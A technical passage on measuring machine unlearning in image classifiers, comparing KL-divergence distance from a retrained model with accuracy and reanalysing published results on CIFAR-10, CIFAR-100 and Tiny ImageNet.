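Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) show in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* that a test that requires a match with the retrained model can reject even correctly retrained models. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and applied several methods to make it forget ten random images. As controls, they retrained on the remaining images, once with half as many training steps and once with a different batch size. A sensible check of forgetting should pass both controls, since neither was trained on the ten images.

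They first used two-sample tests, which decide whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. One of these tests uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y).$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are outputs from the first source, $Y$ and $Y'$ are outputs from the second, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two outputs are. The MMD is large when outputs are more similar to others from their own source than to outputs from the other source.

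Three of the four tests, including MMD, rejected every unlearning method and both retrained controls in every run. Ribero and colleagues then allowed a small difference between the distributions, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This relaxed test still rejected the control retrained with half the steps in every run and the one retrained with another batch size in 40% of runs. It never rejected a crude unlearning method that trains the network on random labels for the forgotten images, so that method did better than retraining by this criterion.

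Ribero and colleagues therefore propose a relative test with three groups of models. The test assumes that the unlearned model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original, and rejects this assumption if the outputs show otherwise. In every run, both controls and the random-label method passed, while fine-tuning, pruning and SSD failed. Ribero and colleagues warn that their versions of the unlearning methods were simplistic, so these results can't be used to rank the methods.

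The relative test measures forgetting better than utility. A badly damaged network may be far from both the retrained model and the original, yet it passes as long as it is not clearly closer to the original. The absolute distance is still needed to detect such damage. The same kind of comparison can be made with the cross-entropy distance by using saved outputs to compute the unlearned model's distance from each of the two models.

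For measuring utility, the reference should use the original model's architecture, optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs. A change in procedure, such as the smaller number of epochs that Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues used for retraining, adds a difference unrelated to the edit. Georgiev and colleagues argue that any useful model trained without the forget set could serve as the reference, even one from a different training procedure, which is reasonable for checking forgetting. Even with the same number of epochs, the retrained model gets fewer updates because the retain set is smaller. The results should state this difference, which is about 10% when 10% of the data is removed.

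### How forgotten classes affect the score

After class removal, an ordinary test set still contains images of the forgotten classes. If a share $f$ of the test images belongs to those classes, the overall distance is

$$d = (1 - f)\, d_{\text{retained}} + f\, d_{\text{forgotten}}.$$

Only the first part concerns utility. Almudévar and Ortega do not state which test images they used for Test CE, but the original model's scores suggest that they included the forgotten classes. On CIFAR-10, the original model scores 1.97 in class removal and 0.48 in random removal. If the nine retained classes also average 0.48 in class removal, the forgotten class must average $(1.97 - 0.9 \times 0.48) / 0.1 \approx 15.4$ nats per image. The last row below shows the result of this calculation for all three datasets.

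| Original model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test CE, random removal | 0.48 | 1.07 | 1.72 |
| Test CE, class removal | 1.97 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Forgotten share of classes | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Inferred distance on forgotten classes | 15.4 | 5.9 | 13.5 |

These are inferences that depend on the assumption about the retained classes, but the conclusion for CIFAR-10 is fairly robust. Even if the retained classes averaged 1.0 instead of 0.48, the forgotten one would still average 10.7. A value of 15 nats is also plausible. The original model correctly classifies 94.4% of the test images from the forgotten class, and the retrained model none. If the class were trucks, the retrained model might be nearly certain that a truck is a car, while the original gave "car" a probability of one in three million, which would produce a value of about 15 nats. Methods that fully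 remove the class score as low as 0.31, which also fits this explanation.

Including the forgotten classes in the test inputs can hide damage to the other classes. Suppose an edit reduces the distance on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 15.4 to 1.0 but raises it on the other nine from 0.48 to 1.2. The overall distance falls from 1.97 to 1.18, so the edit looks like an improvement even though it more than doubled the distance on the classes the model should still handle.

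### Three groups of inputs

It is better to report separate distances for test examples from retained classes, forgotten data and retained training examples. Each needs its own seed-to-seed distance and do-nothing baseline, because retrained models agree more closely on some inputs than on others.

The distance on test images from the retained classes measures utility. When training examples are removed at random, no class is missing, so these images are the whole test set. If a paper reports only one distance, it should be the one on these images.

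Andreou and colleagues measure forgetting on test images of the forgotten class after class removal, and on the forget set itself after random removal. The seed-to-seed distance may be high for a removed class because nothing in training determines how a retrained model should classify it. If trucks are removed, for example, one retrained model may classify them as cars and another, trained with a different seed, as ships. After random removal, the forgotten images are new to the retrained models, just as test images are, so the seed-to-seed distance should be about the same on both.

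Retained training examples show whether the edit disturbed what the model had learned from them. In Almudévar and Ortega's random-removal experiments, the original and retrained models both classify all of these examples correctly. Two retrained models will probably differ little on these examples, which makes small changes easier to detect than on test images. Almudévar and Ortega similarly measure retain accuracy on training examples in this setting to see whether the model keeps what it memorised about specific images.

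A large distance on retained training examples does not always mean lost utility. Georgiev and colleagues found that models unlearned with their own method differed most from the retrained model on these examples. They suspect that the extra training steps partly reversed the original model's overfitting. If the distance on retained test classes stays small, such a change may not matter to users.

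The edit also need not preserve the model's behavior on retained examples. Georgiev, Park and colleagues explain in a post about the work that removing some examples can make a model worse on similar ones that remain. The retrained model reflects this effect, whereas a comparison with the original model would count it as damage.

The images used to report the distance should also be separate from those used to tune the unlearning method. Almudévar and Ortega measure how the strength of the forgetting term, their method's main setting, affects Test CE. The best values are around the one they use in all their experiments. If the same test images served both purposes, their method's reported scores may be somewhat too low. Using half of the test set for tuning and the other half for the final distances avoids this without new data.

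## What a given distance implies about accuracy

A distance of 0.10 nats limits how much the two models' accuracies can differ, but it does not correspond to a fixed number of accuracy points. Calculating the largest accuracy gap that a given distance allows requires relating accuracy to the number of answers that differ between the models, then finding the smallest divergence that can make one answer differ.

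### Accuracy and changed answers

An answer has changed if the retrained and unlearned models name different most likely classes for the same input. The share of changed answers is the top-1 disagreement, $D$. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that only the unlearned model classifies correctly, $b$ the share that only the retrained model classifies correctly, and $c$ the share on which both are wrong but give different answers. Then

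$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{retrained}} = a - b, \qquad D = a + b + c.$$

Neither $a$ nor $b$ can be negative, so the gap is at most $D$. For example, two models that disagree on 3% of test images differ in accuracy by at most three percentage points.

The accuracy gap between the two models is often much smaller than the share of images on which only one of them is right, because gains cancel losses. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, a study of compressed language models, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) write the gap as $V(2f - 1)$. Here $V = a + b$, where $a$ is the share of gains and $b$ the share of losses, and $f = a/V$ is the fraction of changes that are gains. If $V$ is 10%, accuracy stays the same when $f$ is 0.5 and falls by four points when $f$ is 0.3. The distance can't be used to find $f$, because it is computed without labels. The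 retrained model's accuracy does limit the gains, since if it is right on 94% of the images, the unlearned model can improve on at most 6% of them.

Two highly accurate models also agree on most inputs, even if neither learned from the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independent models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of a test set. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of the inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%.

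### The cheapest changed answer

Let $p_1 \ge p_2$ be the retrained model's two largest probabilities for an input, assigned to classes 1 and 2. For the answer to change, the unlearned model must give some other class at least as much probability as class 1. The way to do this that adds the least distance is to lower class 1 and raise class 2 until they tie, after which any further shift toward class 2, however small, changes the answer. Raising a different class instead requires at least as much distance, because every other class starts at least as far behind class 1.

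**Retrained model first.** Treat classes 1 and 2 as a pair. The KL divergence then splits into the divergence between the outputs with the pair merged into one class, and the divergence within the pair, weighted by $p_1 + p_2$. The merged part is zero if the unlearned model keeps the pair's total probability and leaves all other classes alone. Within the pair, the retrained model gives class 1 a share $r = p_1/(p_1 + p_2)$, and the unlearned model gives each class half. The divergence between these two splits is

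$$r \ln \frac{r}{1/2} + (1-r) \ln \frac{1-r}{1/2} = \ln 2 - h(r),$$

where $h(r) = -r \ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$ is the binary entropy in nats. The minimum cost of a changed answer is therefore

$$(p_1 + p_2)\left[\ln 2 - h\!\left(\frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}\right)\right].$$

The required distance never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, however confident the retrained model is, because $h$ is never negative and $p_1 + p_2$ is at most 1.

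**Unlearned model first.** Define a candidate output $q^*$ that gives classes 1 and 2 a probability of $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}/Z$ each and every other class $p_i/Z$. For the probabilities to sum to one,

$$Z = 1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2\sqrt{p_1 p_2} = 1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2.$$

For any output $q$ in which classes 1 and 2 tie, the logarithms of $p_1/p_2$ cancel and

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel q^*) - \ln Z.$$

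The first term on the right is zero when $q = q^*$, so the minimum cost is

$$-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\right).$$

This has no ceiling. It grows without limit as $p_1$ approaches 1.

The same formula follows from a result about attacks on image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) derived the smallest Rényi divergence that can change the top class. Rényi divergences have an adjustable order, and as it approaches 1 they become the KL divergence (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*) and their bound becomes the expression above.

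The table gives both values for increasingly confident retrained models. The last column assumes that every test input has the same $p_1$ and $p_2$, and that the distance is 0.10 nats with the retrained model as the first argument.

| $p_1$, $p_2$ | Cost, retrained first | Cost, unlearned first | Most answers that can change at 0.10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 100% |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.164 | 68% |
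| 0.9, 0.05 | 0.463 | 0.746 | 22% |
| 0.99, 0.005 | 0.66 | 1.93 | 15% |
| 0.9999, 0.00005 | 0.693 | 4.26 | 14% |

With the retrained model first, an average distance of 0.10 nats allows up to about 15% of answers to change, even when that model gives its top class a probability of 0.99. The limit falls to 5% if the unlearned model comes first. The order recommended earlier, with the retrained model first, therefore gives a weaker guarantee that confident answers stay the same.

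When the retrained model is the first argument of the distance, an average above 0.693 nats doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because it is large enough for the unlearned model to answer every input differently from the retrained model. All the Test CE values that Almudévar and Ortega report for Tiny ImageNet are above this level, except the retrained model's, which is zero. The other models may still be accurate, but the distance alone isn't enough to show that they are.

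Anyone who has saved the retrained model's outputs can compute a bound for the actual test set:

1. Calculate the minimum cost for every input.
2. Sort the costs from lowest to highest.
3. Add them up until the next one would take the sum above $N$ times the distance.

Changing the answer on an image requires a minimum distance between the two models' predictions. Adding these minimums from smallest to largest until they use up the total distance gives the largest number of answers that can have changed. Suppose the retrained model gives its top two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 on 500 of 10,000 test images, and 0.99 and 0.005 on the rest. An average distance of 0.10 nats per image gives a total of 1,000 nats. Changing all 500 doubtful answers uses less than 3 nats, and the remainder is enough to change about 1,515 confident ones, so at most about 20% of the answers can have changed.

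### What Pinsker's inequality bounds

Pinsker's inequality relates KL divergence to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)}{2}}.$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any class or group of classes. Because the square root is concave, the average total variation over a test set is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the distance.

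The distance limits how much the average probability of the correct class can differ between the unlearned and retrained models. This average is the accuracy a model would have if it drew each answer at random from its own probabilities. At a distance of 0.10 nats, the averages can differ by at most 22 percentage points. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer gives any information.

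Ordinary accuracy depends only on which class ranks first. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the top class can change only if the total variation on that input is at least half the margin $p_1 - p_2$. The old top class can lose at most the total variation, the new one can gain at most the same amount, and these two changes together must close the margin. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, this means that the KL divergence in either direction must be at least $(p_1 - p_2)^2/2$ for the answer to change. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005, this bound is 0.49 nats, while the exact minimums for the two directions are 0.66 and 1.93.

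Applying Pinsker's inequality to the average gives a much looser bound. If the top two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.005 on every input, an average divergence of 0.10 nats gives a total variation of at most 0.224, which would allow up to 45% of answers to change. The exact limit is 15%. In that worst case, all the divergence comes from the inputs whose answers change, and the average total variation is only 0.075. Total variation is therefore better computed directly from the saved outputs than inferred from the distance.

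### A large distance with no changed answers

An unlearned model can be a large distance from the retrained model and still give the same answers. If the retrained model outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, tripling the scores before the softmax cubes these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 0.974, 0.023 and 0.003. The order of the classes stays the same, but the divergence between the two outputs is 0.56 nats. An unlearned model that did this on every image would have the same accuracy as the retrained model.

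Changing the answer on the same input can add as little as 0.147 nats to the distance, about a quarter of what the overconfidence added. An unlearned model that outputs slightly less than 0.45 for class 1 and slightly more than 0.45 for class 2 gives a different answer but still scores better than the overconfident model.

### Hedging and uniform guesses

The distance can fall without any answer changing, too. Suppose a retrained model is nearly certain of one of ten classes on every image, and the unlearned model names a different class on 5% of them. If the unlearned model gives its own top class a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally, the distance is

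$$0.95 \times (-\ln 0.999) + 0.05 \times \left(-\ln \frac{0.001}{9}\right) = 0.46.$$

If the unlearned model lowers its top probability to 0.95 on every image, the distance falls to 0.31, but accuracy doesn't change because every answer stays the same. The divergence rises from 0.001 to 0.051 nats on the 95% of images where the unlearned and retrained models agree, but the fall from 9.1 to 5.2 nats on the 5% where they disagree outweighs this increase.

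The distance is lowest when the unlearned model's confidence equals its rate of agreement with the retrained model, so the best top probability in this example is 0.95. A method that makes outputs less confident can therefore cut its score by a third without recovering any answers. This may still help users who act on the probabilities, but it should not count as better accuracy.

A model that ignores its input has a bounded distance as long as it guesses evenly. Giving all $K$ classes equal probability results in a distance of $\ln K - H(p)$ on each input, which is at most $\ln K$:

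| Number of classes | Largest distance of a uniform guesser |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 4.61 |
| 200 | 5.30 |

A confident unlearned model can easily have a larger distance than a model that assigns equal probability to every class, which scores 2.30 nats with ten classes. Suppose the retrained model is nearly certain of its answers, and the unlearned model gives its top class a probability of 0.999 and spreads the rest evenly. The unlearned model's distance then exceeds 2.30 nats once the two models disagree on more than about 25% of images, and reaches 2.73 at 30% disagreement. In the class-removal results on CIFAR-10, GKT, a method that works without retained data, has a Test CE of 2.41 despite averaging 46.6% retain accuracy.

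### Evidence from distillation

Distillation researchers have compared top-1 agreement and KL divergence for years. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, so the teacher corresponds to the retrained model. Stanton and colleagues measured both quantities, computing the divergence as KL(teacher ‖ student).

In one experiment, a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-100 to copy another ResNet-20 whose test accuracy was 70.5%. Over ten trials, the student agreed with this teacher on 77.2% of test images, at an average divergence of 0.836 nats. The worst-case calculation allows two models at that distance to disagree on every image, but these disagreed on fewer than a quarter. The bounds show what a distance can rule out, and real models may be far from them.

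Getting closer to the teacher did not always improve accuracy. When Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the training data for a larger network, the student agreed with its teacher more often but its test accuracy fell, because it had been more accurate than the teacher. When the teacher was three networks whose combined predictions were better than the student's, agreement and accuracy rose together.

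In another of their experiments, the models ranked differently on accuracy and on distance from the teacher. They split the CIFAR-100 training images into halves and trained teachers on one half. Students trained on their teacher's outputs for that same half had higher test accuracy than students trained on its outputs for the other half, but they agreed with the teacher less and had a larger KL divergence from it.

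*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) found that distillation improves accuracy much more when students have little training data. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 25.5 points, from 35.4%, with a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, and by 2.1 points, from 74.4%, with all of them. One possible reason is that a student gains more from moving closer to its teacher when it starts out much worse than the teacher. The same reasoning suggests that distance from the retrained model will track accuracy best among badly damaged unlearned models.

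*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) reports a case close to the hedging example. It tested four teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-10, training students to match either the teacher's output probabilities or its internal features. Students agreed with their teachers 95.3% to 95.5% of the time in all eight combinations. But at temperature 1, the KL divergence was 0.14 to 0.19 nats for students that matched features and 0.21 to 0.28 for students that matched outputs. The distance can differ by half or more between models that disagree with their reference almost equally often.

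Differences in confidence are a plausible cause, but Yaşar notes that interpreting the result would require a calibration analysis, which compares models' confidence with how often they are right. The ranking also depended on the temperature. At temperature 4, the output-matching students were closer to the teacher in the two pairs with the smaller student network.

### Evidence from compressed language models

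Developers compress language models to save memory, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). As with unlearning, they want to know whether the edited model still behaves like a reference, here the uncompressed model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. This count excludes cases where both models are wrong but give different answers, which would have raised the figures for multiple-choice tasks by a further 20–40%.

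KL divergence did reflect these changes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its rank correlation with the share of changed answers was 0.981, where 1 would mean that the models had the same order on both measures.

Dutta and colleagues also explain why accuracy barely changed. Answers change most often when the two leading options have similar probabilities, which is where the formulas above give the smallest distance needed to change an answer. The margin between those two probabilities tends to be smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. For a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the average margin on MMLU was 0.758 for correct answers and 0.434 for incorrect ones. After one form of 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones changed. Some of the changed wrong answers became right by chance, which offset many of the losses.

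In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) report that quantized models usually behave differently from the original even when quantization preserves their accuracy and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) object to KL divergence because it is very sensitive to probabilities near zero, which are common after extreme quantization.

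Felicio measured how distance relates to changes in a model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word), using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The share of predictions that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, and grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence. A small change in the scores shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, but the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Halving the KL divergence would therefore remove only about 29% of the changed predictions.

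The conversion factor varied about fourfold between combinations of model and text, from 0.130 to 0.565. At 0.04 nats, that means between 2.6% and 11.3% of answers change. Most of the variation came from how evenly the divergence was spread across tokens. If a few tokens account for most of it, the average can be high even though few answers change. When compressed copies shared a model and text, KL divergence ranked only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, it ranked 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation. This is a good reason not to compare a distance on CIFAR-10 with one on Tiny ImageNet.

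These conversion factors need testing before they are applied to unlearned image classifiers. Felicio warns that they may not hold for fine-tuned models, and Yaşar's students fall outside the range. At 0.28 nats, even the lowest factor would imply that 6.9% of answers differ from the teacher's, but fewer than 5% did.

Whether the distance predicts accuracy depends on how much the model has been damaged. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantized versions of one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 41 of another, Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL divergence and benchmark score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among versions close to the original, it was 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral. Part of this drop comes from how they defined "close", since they chose a cutoff below which the correlation was not statistically significant. Among the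 close Qwen versions, KL divergence still tracked the number of changed results, with a correlation of 0.94, but not whether the changes were improvements.

On programming problems that only one of two models solved, choosing the model with the lower KL divergence picked the successful one in 42% to 49% of cases, slightly less often than a coin toss would.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) appears to contradict this. Across seven models, it reports that accuracy falls roughly linearly as KL divergence rises, even when compression does very little damage. Both results could hold if small accuracy losses follow this trend but chance obscures them when two models are compared. Suppose 3% of answers to a 1,000-question test change between right and wrong, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Chance alone would then shift the score by about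 half a percentage point, enough to hide the difference between two good models.

Two models at the same distance can also differ greatly in accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, at a divergence of 0.10 nats on grade-school mathematics problems. Both changed nearly the same share of tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, a method that also uses the model's activations, raised it by 4.8 points. The loss can exceed the share of changed tokens because each solution contains many tokens and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. For a classifier that gives one answer per image, the accuracy gap still cannot exceed the top-1 disagreement, which can be counted from the same saved outputs.

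## Published results where distance and accuracy disagree

Almudévar and Ortega report both distance and accuracy for thirteen unlearning methods. Their tables show how often the method with the smaller distance is also more accurate.

### The design of the study

The experiments used three image classifiers: a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet. Each experiment removed either whole classes or a random tenth of the training images, and was repeated with five seeds. Nine of the thirteen unlearning methods can use the retained images. The other four are "zero-shot", which here means they can use only the images to be forgotten.

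Representation Unlearning does not change the network's weights. It inserts a small layer just before the final one, trained to pass on the activations of retained images unchanged and to move those of forgotten images towards the average for the whole dataset. The zero-shot version has no retained images, so it uses the final layer's weight vector for each class in place of a typical image of that class.

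The table gives the results of class removal on Tiny ImageNet, in order of retain accuracy. Both accuracies are percentages on test images.

| Method | How it works | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Trains without the ten classes | 59.7 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Representation Unlearning | Inserts a small trained layer | 58.7 | 0.6 | 1.80 |
| NatMU | Blends features of retained images into forgotten ones | 57.2 | 42.2 | 2.26 |
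| Bad Teacher | Copies the original model on retained images and an untrained network on forgotten ones | 56.0 | 8.4 | 2.50 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on retained images | 55.8 | 7.6 | 2.50 |
| Representation Unlearning, zero-shot | Uses class weights in place of retained images | 51.6 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| SISA | Retrains the affected members of an ensemble | 50.2 | 0.0 | 3.05 |
| AMUN | Trains on adversarial examples | 49.9 | 42.8 | 4.40 |
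| SCRUB | Copies the original model on retained images and moves away from it on forgotten ones | 48.9 | 0.0 | 2.11 |
| Boundary Shrinking (zero-shot) | Shifts the decision boundary of the forgotten classes | 47.9 | 22.0 | 4.17 |
| UNSIR | Trains on error-maximising noise, then repairs the damage | 46.9 | 46.3 | 4.91 |
| GKT (zero-shot) | Learns from synthetic substitutes for retained images | 45.5 | 34.0 | 2.20 |
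| Langevin | Runs gradient descent with added noise | 14.0 | 0.2 | 4.08 |
| EMMN (zero-shot) | Also relies on synthetic substitutes | 0.5 | 0.0 | 21.77 |

Almudévar and Ortega use Test CE to measure preserved utility and, after random removal, "overall generalization". When tuning their method, they value it for capturing "global distributional fidelity". They also treat the high scores of Bad Teacher and SISA after random removal as a loss of "model integrity". Of these terms, fidelity describes the distance best, because a model can generalise as well as the retrained one without giving similar probabilities.

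Distance and accuracy agree on the best and worst of the thirteen methods, but much less on those in between. Representation Unlearning has the highest accuracy and the lowest distance. EMMN has a seemingly perfect forget accuracy of 0.0%, but its network has collapsed. Its retain accuracy of 0.5% is no better than guessing among 200 classes, and its Test CE is more than four times the next highest.

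### The rank correlation

A rank correlation shows how closely the two orders match. Rank the thirteen methods from highest to lowest retain accuracy, and again from lowest to highest Test CE. Fine-tuning and Bad Teacher tie at 2.50, so each gets rank 6.5. The squared differences between the two ranks add up to 144.5, and the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 144.5}{13 \times (13^2 - 1)} = 0.60.$$

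GKT ranks eleventh on accuracy and fourth on distance, and this gap contributes 49 of the 144.5 total in squared rank differences. With only thirteen methods, an approximate 95% interval for the rank correlation runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

Much of the agreement between distance and accuracy comes from EMMN and Langevin, the two methods that failed most obviously. The correlation among the other eleven methods is 0.43. Incomplete forgetting explains some of the disagreement, because the correlation is 0.73 among the eight methods with a forget accuracy below 10%.

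The measures correlate more strongly on the smaller datasets, at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 on CIFAR-100. Each cell below gives retain accuracy, forget accuracy and Test CE after class removal.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 94.1 / 0.0 / 0.00 | 74.4 / 1.1 / 0.00 |
| Representation Unlearning | 93.5 / 1.9 / 0.36 | 73.4 / 0.2 / 0.88 |
| NatMU | 92.6 / 0.0 / 0.31 | 71.0 / 35.6 / 1.40 |
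| Bad Teacher | 92.8 / 8.4 / 0.52 | 67.2 / 10.7 / 1.69 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.3 / 12.9 / 0.47 | 69.0 / 5.9 / 1.59 |
| Representation Unlearning, zero-shot | 93.2 / 4.0 / 0.42 | 69.3 / 0.2 / 0.97 |
| SISA | 88.7 / 0.0 / 0.44 | 66.8 / 0.0 / 1.58 |
| AMUN | 93.0 / 0.0 / 0.35 | 64.8 / 44.8 / 2.93 |
| SCRUB | 93.1 / 0.0 / 0.31 | 73.3 / 9.9 / 0.79 |
| Boundary Shrinking | 83.7 / 11.8 / 1.86 | 52.5 / 20.7 / 3.69 |
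| UNSIR | 91.3 / 14.1 / 0.49 | 72.4 / 18.9 / 0.86 |
| GKT | 46.6 / 9.0 / 2.41 | 51.2 / 43.6 / 1.21 |
| Langevin | 62.0 / 0.0 / 1.28 | 32.0 / 0.2 / 2.93 |
| EMMN | 23.3 / 0.0 / 8.51 | 1.2 / 0.0 / 18.78 |

GKT's row for CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret. Its retain accuracy has a standard deviation of 33 points over the five seeds, so at least one run probably failed, yet the standard deviation of its Test CE rounds to zero. Either the failed runs barely changed this distance, or the two numbers come from different sets of runs.

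### Less accurate but closer

SCRUB is 8.3 points less accurate than NatMU on the retained classes of Tiny ImageNet, but its Test CE is lower, at 2.11 against 2.26. Incomplete forgetting could explain this, since NatMU still correctly classifies 42.2% of the test images from forgotten classes and SCRUB none. If those images make up 5% of the test set used for Test CE, as seems likely, NatMU would need to be only 3 nats further than SCRUB from the retrained model on them to account for the gap of 0.15. The original model, which correctly classifies 64.9% of them, is an estimated 13.5 nats from the retrained model on the same images. On the retained classes alone, NatMU may well be closer to the retrained model than SCRUB is.

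Bad Teacher is 7.1 points more accurate than SCRUB and scores 2.50. It recognises few forgotten images, but it trains the network to imitate an untrained network on these images, so its outputs for them should be spread almost evenly over the 200 classes. Such an output can be up to 5.3 nats from the retrained model's. This would add at most 0.27 nats to the overall distance, which is most of the 0.39 gap but not all of it.

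GKT has a lower distance than Bad Teacher, at 2.20, even though it is 10.5 points less accurate on the retained classes. Forgetting can't explain this, because GKT also correctly classifies four times as many forgotten images. Lower confidence is a possible explanation, since it can reduce a model's distance without making it more accurate. This is a guess, because Almudévar and Ortega report no measure of confidence.

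Chance could also explain the disagreement. For both SCRUB and Bad Teacher, the standard deviation of Test CE over the seeds rounds to 1 nat, so the standard error of each average is between 0.2 and 0.7. The gaps in Test CE between these methods and their neighbours are no larger than that. If every method was compared with the same retrained models, some of this variation would cancel in a comparison between methods, but calculating how much would require the results for each seed. The accuracy gaps are much less uncertain, since the standard deviations are about one point or less for SCRUB, NatMU and Bad Teacher. The safest conclusion is that a loss of seven or eight accuracy points produced no visible change in the distance.

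Langevin and AMUN differ far more. Langevin classifies 14.0% of the retained-class images correctly and scores 4.08, while AMUN classifies 49.9% correctly and scores 4.40. AMUN also recognises 42.8% of the forgotten images, which raises its distance. But even if those images were as far from the reference as the original model's 13.5 nats, AMUN's distance on the retained classes would be

$$\frac{4.40 - 0.05 \times 13.5}{0.95} = 3.92.$$

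AMUN's score is barely lower than Langevin's, although AMUN gets more than three times as many answers right. Incomplete forgetting can therefore explain why AMUN's score is lower, but not why the two scores are so close. Noisy training may have left Langevin's network with low confidence in all its predictions, while AMUN's network may make mistakes with high confidence. The published numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

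### The penalty on SISA

SISA removes the forgotten data exactly, but its Test CE on Tiny ImageNet is 3.05, worse than seven of the other twelve methods, all of which only approximate forgetting.

Some of SISA's distance from the retrained model reflects lost utility, since its retain accuracy is 9.5 points lower. But SISA is also 0.94 nats further from the retrained model than SCRUB is, even though the two methods have nearly the same retain accuracy (50.2% and 48.9%) and both have a forget accuracy of zero.

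The most likely reason is a difference in training procedure. For Tiny ImageNet, SISA uses 20 shards and averages the scores of the networks trained on them, while the retrained model is a single network trained on all the retained data. The learning rate is 0.1 for SISA and 0.001 for the retrained model. Averaging the scores of many networks can also change how confident the output is. The distance penalizes SISA for these differences, although none of them concerns the forgotten data. A second SISA ensemble, trained on the retained data with another seed, would be a fairer reference for judging the deletion. The single retrained model is still the right reference for measuring how much utility SISA loses compared with ordinary training.

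SISA has an accuracy of 50.2% and a Test CE of 3.05. The figures given earlier, 58.9% and 1.87, were incorrect. They were used as evidence that Test CE is not a difference in average label loss. Representation Unlearning supports the same argument, because it is only one point less accurate than the retrained model but still has a Test CE of 1.80.

### Random removal

After random removal, Almudévar and Ortega measure retain accuracy on training images but the distance on test images. Each cell below gives both values. UNSIR is missing because it can't remove random examples.

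| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Unlearning | 100.0 / 0.14 | 99.9 / 0.69 | 100.0 / 1.13 |
| AMUN | 99.9 / 0.16 | 100.0 / 0.86 | 100.0 / 1.25 |
| NatMU | 99.7 / 0.22 | 99.4 / 1.38 | 99.5 / 2.14 |
| Representation Unlearning, zero-shot | 99.2 / 0.45 | 99.9 / 0.81 | 98.5 / 1.69 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.2 / 0.31 | 98.5 / 1.43 | 97.8 / 2.15 |
| SISA | 96.7 / 0.41 | 87.2 / 1.84 | 91.3 / 2.88 |
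| Bad Teacher | 88.7 / 0.85 | 71.5 / 3.28 | 78.3 / 3.71 |
| GKT | 41.3 / 2.55 | 56.0 / 9.27 | 63.3 / 2.05 |
| Boundary Shrinking | 95.5 / 0.51 | 29.9 / 7.68 | 55.0 / 5.60 |
| SCRUB | 99.9 / 0.18 | 100.0 / 0.80 | 54.5 / 1.25 |
| Langevin | 97.9 / 0.42 | 31.3 / 2.92 | 14.8 / 3.92 |
| EMMN | 15.0 / 11.50 | 1.2 / 18.73 | 0.5 / 19.01 |

The two lowest values on CIFAR-10 are 0.14 and 0.16, not 0.13 and 0.18 as stated earlier.

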